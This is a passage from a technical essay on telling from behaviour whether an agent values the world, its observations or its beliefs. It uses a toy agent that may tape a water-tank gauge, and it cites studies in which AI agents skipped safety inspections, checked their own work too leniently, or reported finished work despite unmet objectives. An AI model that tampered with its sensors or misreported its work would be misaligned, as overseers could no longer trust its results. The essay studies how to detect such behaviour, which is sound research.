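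In the tank example, wrongly assuming that the agent doesn't know about the tape is safer than wrongly assuming that it does. If there is only an even chance that it knows, filling the tank favours the state hypothesis by 1.7 to 1, down from 3.8 to 1 when it certainly knows. Taping the gauge still favours the observation hypothesis by 5.25 to 1, because an agent that tapes the gauge must know that it can. Clean behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than tampering unless experimenters have first shown the agent how the tape works.

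False beliefs can also mislead the observer in the other direction. An agent that wants water may tape the gauge because it thinks this is likely to fill the tank (see the section on inferring rewards). *Math for AI safety* describes how to work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour if its goal is already known, but here the observer knows neither. Letting the agent see the empty tank each time it tapes the gauge can help, because an agent that wants water should then soon stop. If it keeps taping, a false belief about the tape can hardly explain it, unless the agent is very slow to learn.

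It is harder to tell whether a reading is an end in itself or a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Standard methods that learn rewards from people's choices assume that each choice reflects only the immediate reward, although people also consider what their choices will lead to. The paper proves that if the method learns from comparisons between single steps, and people choose by how good the resulting state is overall, the learned reward is the long-term value of each state. The method then treats every useful intermediate state as a goal.

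This can go badly wrong. In their example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 per step to reach a goal with a large reward. It then returns to a starting state, where it gets no reward and usually stays for a long time. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is even a twentieth of the goal's, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. Such a small error has this effect because the goal is hard to revisit, while the intermediate state is easy to stay in.

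A state-valuing agent can also have a good reason to tape the gauge. Suppose an operator shuts down the pumping station whenever the final reading is "empty", and keeping the station open is worth x to the agent because it can then fill more tanks later. Filling the tank is worth 0.7 + 0.9x and taping the gauge is worth 0.4 + x, so the agent should tape the gauge if it expects to fill enough tanks later that x is greater than 3. Removing the consequence of the reading separates the hypotheses. If the operator stops acting on the gauge, or the agent knows that the station will close tomorrow anyway, x falls to 0 and this agent should go back to filling the tank, while an agent that wants the reading for its own sake should keep taping the gauge.

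### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that experiments like these measure anything in the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal can be objective, and that such a measure shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. One reason they give is that the same behavior fits many descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry, and nobody can list all the possibilities. They also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the agent, since a mouse may be looking for cheese while it is aware only of looking for something yellow.

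They are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. Different sets of weights can do the same task, which makes classification hard. Raw weights are also an unpromising place to look, so the result is weak evidence that networks contain no trace of their goals.

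In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) support part of this argument with a theorem. They model a system purely by its inputs and outputs, and prove that any deterministic behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal in some environment. Usually there are many such combinations of goal and environment. They conclude that treating a system as an agent is optional and can generally be done in many ways.

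One reply is that the tank experiments don't need an objective measure of goals. They only test which of two descriptions better predicts whether the agent will use the tape. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that several descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour when tape is available, so the agent's choices can show which is more accurate there. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using measures of goal-directedness as heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They propose watching how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is close to offering an agent tape and seeing what it does.

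Experiments can show whether a mouse wants cheese or something yellow. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants something yellow will treat a block of yellow wax differently once they have found out what it is. The mouse's awareness doesn't matter for this test.

The problem of how finely to describe a goal is more serious. No finite number of trials can rule out an agent that values the water except on Tuesdays, or one that tampers only with a kind of sensor that nobody has tested. Observers therefore need to decide which situations they want to predict. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for when an observer can predict behaviour without identifying the reward. They studied agents in a windy grid, where the wind blows regardless of what the agent does, so the reward can never be identified. After watching agents under four wind patterns, they learned nothing more by adding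 others, and any reward that fitted the four also produced the best policy under new wind patterns. Similarly, an observer can predict whether an agent will tape the gauge without knowing its exact goal, provided that every goal consistent with its behaviour leads to the same choice. Trials without tape cannot narrow the goals that far.

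## Seeking and avoiding information as evidence about goals

Observers can also learn about an agent's goal from what it tries to find out. Suppose the tank agent can read the gauge before it acts, or measure the water with a dipstick. The *value of information* from either check is the expected value of the best action chosen after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best action chosen without it. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) point out in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* that an agent in a standard POMDP gets no reward just for knowing things. Information helps such an agent only if it leads to more reward later.

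### Why free information is worth having

Suppose there is no tape, and the state-valuing agent can read the gauge without penalty before it chooses. Each entry in this table is the probability of a reading times the value of the action after that reading.

| Action | "Full" reading | "Empty" reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Fill the tank | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.70 |
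| Best action for each reading | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Without the reading, the agent has to pick a whole row, and the best row is worth 0.70. With the reading, it can pick the best entry in each column, which is worth 0.80, so the reading is worth 0.10.

In any table of this kind, picking the best entry in each column gives at least as much as picking the best row:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

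Here j stands for the actions, k for the possible results, and f(j, k) for the entries. This inequality is the core of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, by which an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by taking free information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race, when a probability based on one fact, such as who the jockey is, is also correct relative to that fact. Good answered that people who use more evidence can expect to do better. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

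The gain is zero if the agent would do the same thing after every result. For instance, a state-valuing agent that has seen two "full" readings is about 99% sure that the tank is full. A third reading is worth nothing to it, because even an "empty" one would leave it 90% sure, and it would still wait. An agent that turns down a free look may therefore already be sure enough that the result wouldn't change what it does.

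*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if an agent can achieve any pattern of risks with the first that it can achieve with the second. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that this definition is equivalent to an alternative one even for experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Kosenko (2021) gives the modern form of the result: every agent that maximises expected utility finds experiment A at least as good as experiment B exactly when B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's. A gauge that is right 70% of the time is a garbling of the tank's gauge, since flipping a quarter of the tank gauge's readings at random would give the same accuracy. A taped gauge is also a garbling, because it replaces every reading with "full". An agent that uses a reading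 only as evidence therefore has no reason to prefer the taped gauge.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the conditions of Good's theorem in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must be free and must not change anything that matters. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, so it is useless when they need it. The agent must also expect to interpret the result correctly and to act sensibly on it. Skyrms's counterexamples are a prisoner whose captor is about to make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns the truth and then picks the worst option. The agent need not learn any definite fact. Its present belief need only be the average, weighted by probability, of the beliefs it might hold afterwards, as when a reading will move the tank agent from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1.

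The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates actions. In an example from Skyrms, a tester has put a million dollars under an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a visible thousand dollars. She offers you a peek under the box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who peek. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. Such an agent expects that if it peeks, it will take the thousand dollars as well, whatever it sees. Peeking would therefore be a sign that the box is empty, so the agent refuses.

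### What looking shows about the tank agent

The theorem also applies to an agent that does not care about the world. An early look at the gauge is valuable to the observation-valuing agent because a full tank makes a "full" reading more likely at the end. Without the look, its best option is to fill the tank, which is worth 0.6. After an early "full" reading, waiting is worth 0.82 to it, and after an "empty" one, filling is still worth 0.6. The average is 0.71, so the look is worth 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 it is worth to the state-valuing agent. A perfect dipstick is worth exactly 0.15 to both. Seeing an agent measure the water is therefore almost no evidence that it cares about the water, since an agent that wants the gauge to read "full" should be just as eager to measure it.

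The two agents differ once somebody has taped the gauge and they know it. Without the dipstick, the state-valuing agent chooses between waiting, worth 0.5, and filling, worth 0.7. With the dipstick, it can wait if the tank is full and fill it otherwise, which is worth 0.85 on average, so the dipstick is still worth 0.15 to it. The observation-valuing agent will get its "full" reading whether it waits or fills, so it should wait regardless of what the dipstick shows, and the dipstick is worth nothing to it.

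A single acceptance is weak evidence, though, because little reward is at stake. If β is 5 and the dipstick is free, the state-valuing agent accepts it with probability 0.68 and the observation-valuing agent with probability 0.5, which favours the state hypothesis by only 1.4 to 1. The agent's next action is stronger evidence. If the dipstick shows that the tank is empty while the taped gauge reads "full", the state-valuing agent fills the tank with probability 0.97 and the observation-valuing agent with probability 0.18, so filling favours the state hypothesis by 5.3 to 1.

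Watching the second step also helps rule out curiosity as the reason an agent checks the dipstick. Engineers sometimes reward agents for reducing their uncertainty, and Cooper and Velasquez study a bonus equal to the information gained, measured in nats. The dipstick provides 0.69 nats when the tank is equally likely to be full or empty. An agent that wanted a "full" reading and also got this bonus would therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.69 to use a dipstick that could not help it get that reading, and then leave the tank empty. Cooper and Velasquez found that their bonus usually helped, but in a test problem where a wrong choice lost as much reward as a right one gained, it made the agent gather more information than the rewards justified. An observer can detect such an agent by adding a penalty for using the dipstick, because an agent that values the state of the tank should accept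 a penalty of no more than 0.15.

A stronger test uses the agent's own sensor. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, if an observation affects reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. An early gauge reading affects the state-valuing agent's reward in this way. That agent would gain 0.10 if it could remove the tape and then read the gauge before acting. By removing it, the observation-valuing agent would give up a guaranteed "full" reading, worth 1, for a situation worth 0.71. With β = 5, removing the tape favours the state hypothesis by 3.3 to 1.

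### Agents that would rather not look

Neither of these agents ever has a reason to refuse a free look, because the observation-valuing agent's reward depends only on the final reading. Suppose instead that an agent gets +1 each time it sees a "full" reading, −1 each time it sees an "empty" one, and 0 if it doesn't look. If it believes that the tank is full with probability p, it expects a "full" reading with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Looking is then worth

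2 × (0.1 + 0.8p) − 1 = 1.6p − 0.8

This is negative when p is below one half, so the agent refuses a free look whenever it thinks the tank is more likely empty than full. If p is above one half, it looks again and again, even when it has nothing left to learn. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the look itself affects the agent's reward.

People often behave like this. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) proposed a model in which paying attention to news makes good news more pleasant and bad news more painful. Under this model, investors should check their investments more often after good news than after bad. The researchers found this pattern when they compared weekly market returns with total daily logins at the American investment company Vanguard and the Swedish pension authority.

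Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, tested the idea using daily logins to individual investors' accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors also logged in far more often than they traded, so most logins did not lead directly to a decision. Those who held only bonds logged in more when shares fell than when shares rose, which is hard to explain by a general reluctance to think about falling markets. Investors whose logins dropped sharply after declines in one year tended to show the same pattern the next year. An earlier, smaller study by Gherzi and colleagues had found mixed results.

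The investors in this study might still have been avoiding news, since someone who knows that the market has fallen may not know how their own portfolio has changed. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) separated learning new information from looking again at information already known. It used records from the British broker Barclays Stockbroking to follow investors after they bought a share, and found that gains on that share led to more logins than losses did. Investors who logged in on a Saturday were more likely to log in again on the Sunday if the share had gained on the Friday, although the market was closed and there was nothing new to see.

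They also ran three online experiments. In the first, investors received an email telling them how one of their shares had done over the past six months and inviting them to a paid survey about it. They were 20.8% more likely to take the survey if the share had gained than if it had lost. In the second, doubling the payment had a smaller effect than a gain did. The third offered some people further information about their share, which made little difference. Investors whose share had lost already knew the bad news and gave up money to avoid thinking about it, much as the agent scored on each reading would give up reward to avoid seeing a gauge that it expects to read "empty".

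The evidence on medical tests is similar. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites research by Oster and colleagues in which people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disease, tended to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test for it. One proposed explanation is that people enjoy their optimism and don't want to lose it. *Subjective functions* derives avoidance from overestimation alone. Accurate information will on average disappoint an agent that overestimates its prospects, so if the agent can anticipate this, it will avoid gathering information. An agent that underestimates its prospects will seek information for the opposite reason.

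People who refuse the test probably care a great deal about whether they have the disease, and the result would be painful for that reason. The tank example shows that a small weight on readings is enough to cause avoidance. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a full tank, plus or minus a small amount λ for each "full" or "empty" reading it sees before acting, and believes that the tank is full with probability 0.3. Looking would add 0.032 to its reward on average by improving its decision, but subtract 0.32λ on average through unwelcome readings. The agent therefore refuses to look if λ is above 0.1, and at that threshold it still cares ten times as much about the water as about any early reading. Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs can also lead it to refuse free information, if they are concave in those beliefs.

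### Other reasons for not looking

An agent may avoid information because of its cost, even if it would not mind what it saw. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) models an agent that pays for each update and chooses the best times to update. The agent may check less often after bad news than after good because its decisions are more sensitive to change in one situation than in the other. The paper does not claim that investors are that rational, but their login patterns alone cannot show that they find looking unpleasant. In an experiment, the observer can control for these factors by making information free and equally useful after good and bad news.

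An agent may also refuse to look because it doesn't trust what it will do afterwards. Skyrms's compulsive loser is an extreme case. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors prone to the ostrich effect traded less in falling markets, and suggest that not looking may protect them from overreacting. A state-valuing tank agent could have a similar reason not to read the gauge if it tended to panic at "empty" readings and drain the tank. To test this, the observer could let the agent commit to a sensible plan for each reading before it looks. An agent that was protecting itself from its own mistakes should then be willing to look.

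A third reason to avoid information is that somebody may be watching. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, cites experiments by Dana and colleagues in which people dividing money used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. An agent that cares only about its penalties could do the same if an operator fined it for knowingly leaving a tank empty, but not for doing so by accident. It would refuse the dipstick if anyone could find out what it had learned, and otherwise accept it.

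Some agents fail to notice that information is useful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), language-model agents came across solutions to their tasks while exploring and often did not use them. The paper considers whether the agents avoided the solutions on purpose, for example because they suspected a trap. It argues against this because agents with more room to reason used the solutions more often, whereas deliberate avoidance should not decrease with more reasoning.

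### Do AI agents avoid checking?

Tafveez's study is close to a direct test of avoidance in AI models. It gives a model the job of launching a system, such as a fraud detector or a medical tool, and lets it inspect safety evidence first or launch without it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing. Tafveez varied the probability and severity of a problem, the points deducted for inspecting and the way the evidence was presented, and ran four models five times on each of the resulting 900 scenarios. When inspecting carried no deduction or obligations, every model inspected every time, as it should according to Good's theorem. A 60-point deduction reduced inspection to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. These figures come from 50 scenarios, some of which Tafveez chose because they had been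 sensitive to presentation, so they don't describe the models' behaviour in general.

When the stated probability of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, three of the models inspected 13 to 21 percentage points more often, and Opus 4.8 inspected nearly always at both levels. An agent that dislikes bad news should inspect less often when bad news is more likely, so the models did not behave like such an agent. But they responded to probability much less than the points would justify. If every problem caused a failed launch, inspecting would save 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. Giving up 60 points to inspect would then make sense only at 70%. The models responded far more to how severe a problem would be. Their explanations nearly always cited expected value, but Tafveez warns that such explanations don't show what drove the choice.

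When inspecting carried no direct penalty but created a duty to fix any problem, which could delay or cancel the launch, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. It inspected 86% of the time when the duty remained but the cancellation clause was removed. The low rate in the first version looked like avoidance, but inspecting could itself cancel the launch, so a model that wanted the launch points had an ordinary reason not to inspect. When inspecting carried a direct penalty, language about duties made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, perhaps because it made inspection seem like a required procedure.

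Those models were judging a system they were about to launch, whereas *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines how ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands judge their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues reconstructed the computer's state when each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it. The agents went on to check their solution 99.53% of the time, but they found only 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49.36% of the errors they found. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct.

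Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), they ran tests on 99.7% of their first attempts, and in 61.3% the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. Neither running the project's own test suite nor finishing with a pass was associated with fewer silent misses. *Into the Unknown* (2026) studied agents working on open scientific problems with no time limit and plenty of computing power. Manual inspection of 64 of the 105 submissions found that agents often treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was done, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. One agent acknowledged that it had not met some of the scientific objectives and wrote the paper anyway.

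Such lenient checks are consistent with both hypotheses. An agent that wants working code may write a poor test because the misunderstanding that caused an error in the code can also keep the test from catching it. An agent that wants to see the test pass has no reason to write a better one. To distinguish the two, researchers could offer the agent an independent test, which it could run without effort or penalty, after its own test has passed. This test would serve the same purpose as the dipstick beside the taped gauge, and the agent's response to a failure would again be more informative than whether it ran the test.

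Agents may also check less as they gain experience. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) used methods from long-term health studies to follow 106 agents, built on nine models, through the same 20 data-analysis tasks. The agents checked the data before deciding how to analyse it, for example to see whether the units made sense, in 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten. Those that had checked more on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong, even when compared with agents built on the same model. Jiang and Colditz treat this as an association because they did not control how much each agent checked. The decline in checking need not be avoidance, since wrong or missing answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%, and an agent that knows its environment needs fewer checks. If agents were avoiding information, they would skip checks mostly when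 they had reason to expect a bad result.

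## Rewards that depend on the agent's own beliefs

Investors who stop checking their accounts when the market falls seem to care about what they would learn as well as about their money. A belief-dependent reward, ρ(b), can describe such an agent directly. Engineers adopted these rewards for nearly the opposite purpose, to build machines that actively seek information.

### Rewarding a machine for knowing

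Araya-López and colleagues call a POMDP with a belief-dependent reward a *ρ-POMDP*. Everything except the reward is the same as in an ordinary POMDP. For gathering information, a common choice is negative entropy:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Here |S| is the number of states. For the tank, this reward is 0 when the agent thinks full and empty are equally likely, 0.53 when it gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and 1 when it is certain of either.

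A designer may want one system to gather information and leave its use to somebody else. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) describes a surveillance system that can use only a few of its sensors at a time. The system may detect suspicious activity, but a person decides how to react, so the reward for information stands in for a decision made outside the model. Araya-López and colleagues themselves raise the objection that information is always a means to something else, which a properly stated problem would reward instead. This is true of some problems, such as diagnosis, where the system can get its reward for a correct final diagnosis.

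The new reward makes planning harder. In an ordinary POMDP, the expected total reward of any fixed plan is linear in the starting belief, because it is an average over states. The value of the best plan at each belief is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines (or planes, if there are more than two states), and planners store those lines. If the tank agent gets no reading before it acts, waiting has value b, where b is b(full), and filling has value 0.7. The upper edge is flat at 0.7 until b reaches 0.7, and then it rises with b.

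When ρ is curved, a finite set of lines no longer gives the exact value function. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is *convex*, meaning that it curves upwards like b², then the value function is convex too. A planner can then approximate ρ by the highest of several of its tangents at each point and use much the same method as before. For ρ = b², the tangents at 0, 0.5 and 1 give an approximation that is never more than 0.0625 too low. An error of e at each step adds up to at most e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

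Some planners simulate many futures, each following a single hidden state, and average the rewards. That works for R(s) but not for ρ(b), because the agent's uncertainty can't be computed from one state. Thomas and colleagues therefore simulate a small group of possible states in each future. In continuous environments, the work of estimating entropy grows with the square of the number of samples. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, cut this work by orders of magnitude by updating the old estimate instead of starting again. Yotam and Indelman (2023), in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*, consider robots that map their surroundings, where future observations may include thousands of landmarks. Their robot compares upper and lower bounds on the expected reward from each action, which take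 less computation than the reward itself.

### Why curvature decides

If reading o has probability P(o) and leads to belief b_o, the agent's current belief b is the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it may hold after the reading, Σ P(o) b_o.

Suppose the agent has no decisions left to make. If ρ is linear, the average reward after a look equals the reward without it, so the agent is indifferent. If ρ is convex, some straight line ℓ touches it at b and lies on or below it everywhere else. Therefore

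Σ P(o) ρ(b_o) ≥ Σ P(o) ℓ(b_o) = ℓ(b) = ρ(b)

This is Jensen's inequality, and it means that an agent with a convex ρ never loses by looking. If ρ is *concave*, curving downwards like √b, the line lies above it and the inequality reverses, so the agent never gains. The gauge and a perfect dipstick give these expected rewards, starting from a belief of 0.5:

| Reward | No look | Gauge | Dipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
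| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b² | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| √b | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The state-valuing agent corresponds to the top row, yet it seeks information when it still has to choose an action, because the upper edge of several straight lines is convex. To find out whether ρ itself is curved, an experimenter has to remove the decisions. Suppose the tank agent can no longer act and will get no more gauge readings, and someone offers it the dipstick. The state-valuing and observation-valuing agents would gain nothing from using it. An agent with ρ = b² would give up as much as 0.25 units of reward to use it, and one with ρ = √b would give up as much as 0.21 to avoid learning the result.

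A reward can also curve differently over different ranges of belief. Thomas and colleagues describe an agent that watches a museum and gets a reward whenever its confidence about where a certain visitor is exceeds a threshold. A tank agent that got 1 for being more than 80% sure either way would take one free look at the gauge, since either reading would make it 90% sure. It would refuse a second free look, which would have an 18% chance of returning it to 50%. By contrast, a state-valuing agent that had seen one "full" reading and could still act would gain 0.036 from looking again.

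### Expected free energy

*Active inference* is a framework, popular in neuroscience, that describes perception and action as ways of minimising a single quantity. An active-inference agent chooses the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*. With the sign reversed, this is a sum of two rewards:

Σ P(o) ln P̃(o) + expected information gain

P̃(o) is a probability distribution that gives higher values to the observations the agent prefers. The second term is the information bonus described earlier, measured in nats. The most common version of expected free energy thus adds a belief-dependent reward to an observation-based one.

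In the tank example, suppose an agent with the added information term prefers a "full" reading to an "empty" one by 1 nat. If it waits, the final reading from the working gauge also gives it 0.37 nats of information, so waiting is worth 0.87. Filling the tank is worth 0.6, since the agent then knows the tank is full and learns nothing from the gauge. Taping the gauge is worth 0.9, also with no information gained. The agent still tapes the gauge, but it would stop if the penalty for taping exceeded about 0.13, whereas the plain observation-valuing agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.4. The information term gives the agent a reason to keep its sensor working but no reason to fill the tank.

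The information term may reflect a limit in how the agent plans more than something the agent values. Active inference usually plans as though the agent will never update its beliefs along the way, so it overlooks the benefit of checking something first and deciding later. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* proves that the information bonus partly makes up for this. The proof assumes, among other things, that the task rewards are strong enough to keep information from distracting the agent. Newer versions plan for belief updates but keep the bonus, so they may gather too much information.

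Cooper and Velasquez use the task's own rewards in place of P̃ and plan for belief updates. They prove that minimising expected free energy is then the same as solving a ρ-POMDP whose belief-dependent reward is the expected information gain, with a weight of exactly 1. The proof covers tasks where observing doesn't change the hidden state, such as medical imaging but not biopsies. They compared their agent with a planner that looked equally far ahead but had no information-gain bonus. On a diagnosis task with four conditions and two noisy tests, their agent was right 97.1% of the time and the plain planner 89.2%. In a search for a hidden target among 64 squares, planning only two steps ahead, the figures were 66.5% and 2.5%. One would expect such gaps if the bonus compensates for short-sighted planning. With a single test to choose from, as in the Tiger problem, the two agents did equally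 well.

Cooper and Velasquez argue that the weight of 1 follows from the theory, so designers no longer have to tune it by hand. But the weight is meaningful only relative to the size of the other rewards. Doubling those rewards halves the relative importance of information, although it would never change an ordinary agent's choices. This mattered little in their tests, where any weight between 0.5 and 2 gave almost the same reward. An observer who knows that the agent has this bonus can also infer the scale of its rewards, which is normally hidden, from how much it gives up for useless information.

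### Hope and dread

Economists have also studied rewards that depend on beliefs. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends the standard theory of choice to people who have feelings of anticipation before they learn the outcome. Their preferences may be inconsistent over time, and the paper uses an investment example to show how anticipation could affect asset prices.

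In his lecture *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), Andrew Caplin works through a medical case. A patient may or may not have an incurable disease that will begin in ten years. Let p be the patient's belief that they are healthy. If they are in fact healthy, their utility is αp + (1 − α), and if they are ill it is βp, so hope is pleasant in both cases. As long as the patient's belief is accurate, their expected utility is

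K(p) = p[αp + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)βp = Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β

A test that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ changes expected utility by (α − β)δ². The patient wants the test if α is larger than β, meaning that hope matters more to people who turn out to be well, and prefers not to know if α is smaller. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, a test that would move p from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 lowers expected utility by 0.064.

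The utility in this example depends on both the truth and the belief, and for each possible truth it is linear in the belief. The curvature appears only because an accurate test makes hope more common among the healthy and rarer among the ill. An observer who saw only accurate beliefs could replace this utility with K(p) without noticing a difference.

Caplin also shows how dread can interfere with action. Taking a precaution against a disease lowers the risk, but it also brings the disease to mind. If fear is proportional to risk times attention, a precaution that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% reduces fear unless it more than doubles attention, while one that cuts the risk only to 16% increases fear if attention rises by more than a quarter. A more alarming health campaign would then discourage people from taking the weaker precaution. *Anticipatory Utility*, a list of Caplin's papers on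 the subject, includes a scheme for encouraging AIDS testing among people who are afraid of the result.

### Tampering and forgetting

An agent whose reward is b(full) has no use for tape that it remembers, which is why Everitt and colleagues could propose belief-based rewards as a remedy for tampering. (A concave reward makes a small exception. If an agent with ρ = √b could not fill the tank, it would pay up to 0.075 to tape the gauge, just to be spared the reading.)

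Tampering would help the agent if it also deceived the agent. Caplin makes a related point about combinations of beliefs and outcomes, such as believing that two outcomes are equally likely when one has a 90% chance. He calls such combinations "not personally feasible" because people with accurate beliefs cannot choose them for themselves, but adds that they may be feasible strategically. Another person could bring one about by withholding the facts, and an agent that can erase its own memory could withhold them from its later self.

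Suppose the experimenter offers the tank agent a way to forget. It may tape the gauge and then lose all memory of having done so, believing that it simply waited. The "full" reading will then raise its belief to 0.9. Before any reading, its options are worth:

| Action | State-valuing agent | Observation-valuing agent | Belief-valuing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fill the tank | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
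| Tape the gauge and remember | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Tape the gauge and forget | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only the belief-valuing agent cares whether it will remember using the tape. An experimenter could therefore test for this agent by running two trials, one with ordinary tape and one where using the tape always erases the memory of using it. With β = 5, the probability of leaving the tape alone in the ordinary trial and using it in the other is 0.47 for the belief-valuing agent, 0.19 for the observation-valuing agent and 0.12 for the state-valuing agent.

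The agent must also forget the offer. If it remembers that it could have taped the gauge and erased the memory, a "full" reading will make it suspicious. If it thinks there is an even chance that it did so, the reading raises its belief that the tank is full only to 0.63. Taping and forgetting is better than filling the tank only if the agent later thinks the chance that it taped the gauge is less than one in seven. An agent that can predict its own choices well may therefore be hard to fool.

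Forgetting can also test for the opposite behaviour. The experimenter offers to let the agent fill a tank that has no gauge, after which the agent will forget having filled it. The state-valuing agent should still give up 0.3 to fill it, since the tank will be full. For the belief-valuing agent, filling is worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, because it will end up as unsure as before. With β = 5, filling favours the state hypothesis over the belief hypothesis by 4 to 1. This version needs no deception, and an agent that suspects it might have filled the tank would be right.

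Other belief-dependent rewards create different incentives to use the eraser. An agent rewarded for certainty about the water level, whatever that level is, would leave the gauge untaped and read it. An agent rewarded for information gain might use the eraser repeatedly. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* proves that this reward is concave in the agent's belief before it looks, so the agent can gain the most information when it is most uncertain. It would gain another 0.69 nats each time it forgot the water level and measured it again.

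These tests are more practical for artificial agents than for people, since experimenters can often reset an agent's memory or delete its notes. But the agent must understand beforehand that it will forget, and experimenters would need to establish that understanding separately.

### What the third hypothesis adds

As the earlier example of rewarded guesses showed, some belief-dependent rewards can be rewritten as world-state rewards. Satsangi and colleagues prove this for every reward that is the maximum of finitely many lines, such as the three tangents to b². Each tangent corresponds to a bet on whether the tank is full. The tangent at 0 gives a reward of 0 either way, the one at 0.5 gives 0.75 if the tank is full and −0.25 if it is empty, and the one at 1 gives 1 if it is full and −1 if it is empty. An agent with a belief of 0.9 that the tank is full picks the last bet and expects 0.8,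 close to the 0.81 that ρ = b² would give. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) adds a bound on the error when the agent gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It notes that systems trained this way to classify images or answer questions are solving nearly the same problem as systems built to gather information.

An observer who cannot see the agent's private bets therefore cannot tell whether the agent likes knowing things or is betting on them. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the agent will do.

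Avoiding information is different, because the value of the best of several bets is always convex in the agent's belief. No set of bets on the world therefore makes an agent refuse free information that affects nothing else. An observation-based reward can, as with the agent that loses a point for every "empty" reading. Offering the same news through another channel distinguishes this case from a belief-based reward. The agent that dislikes "empty" readings does not mind the dipstick, but the agent with ρ = √b dislikes it even more than the gauge, since it loses 0.21 by using the dipstick and 0.07 by reading the gauge.

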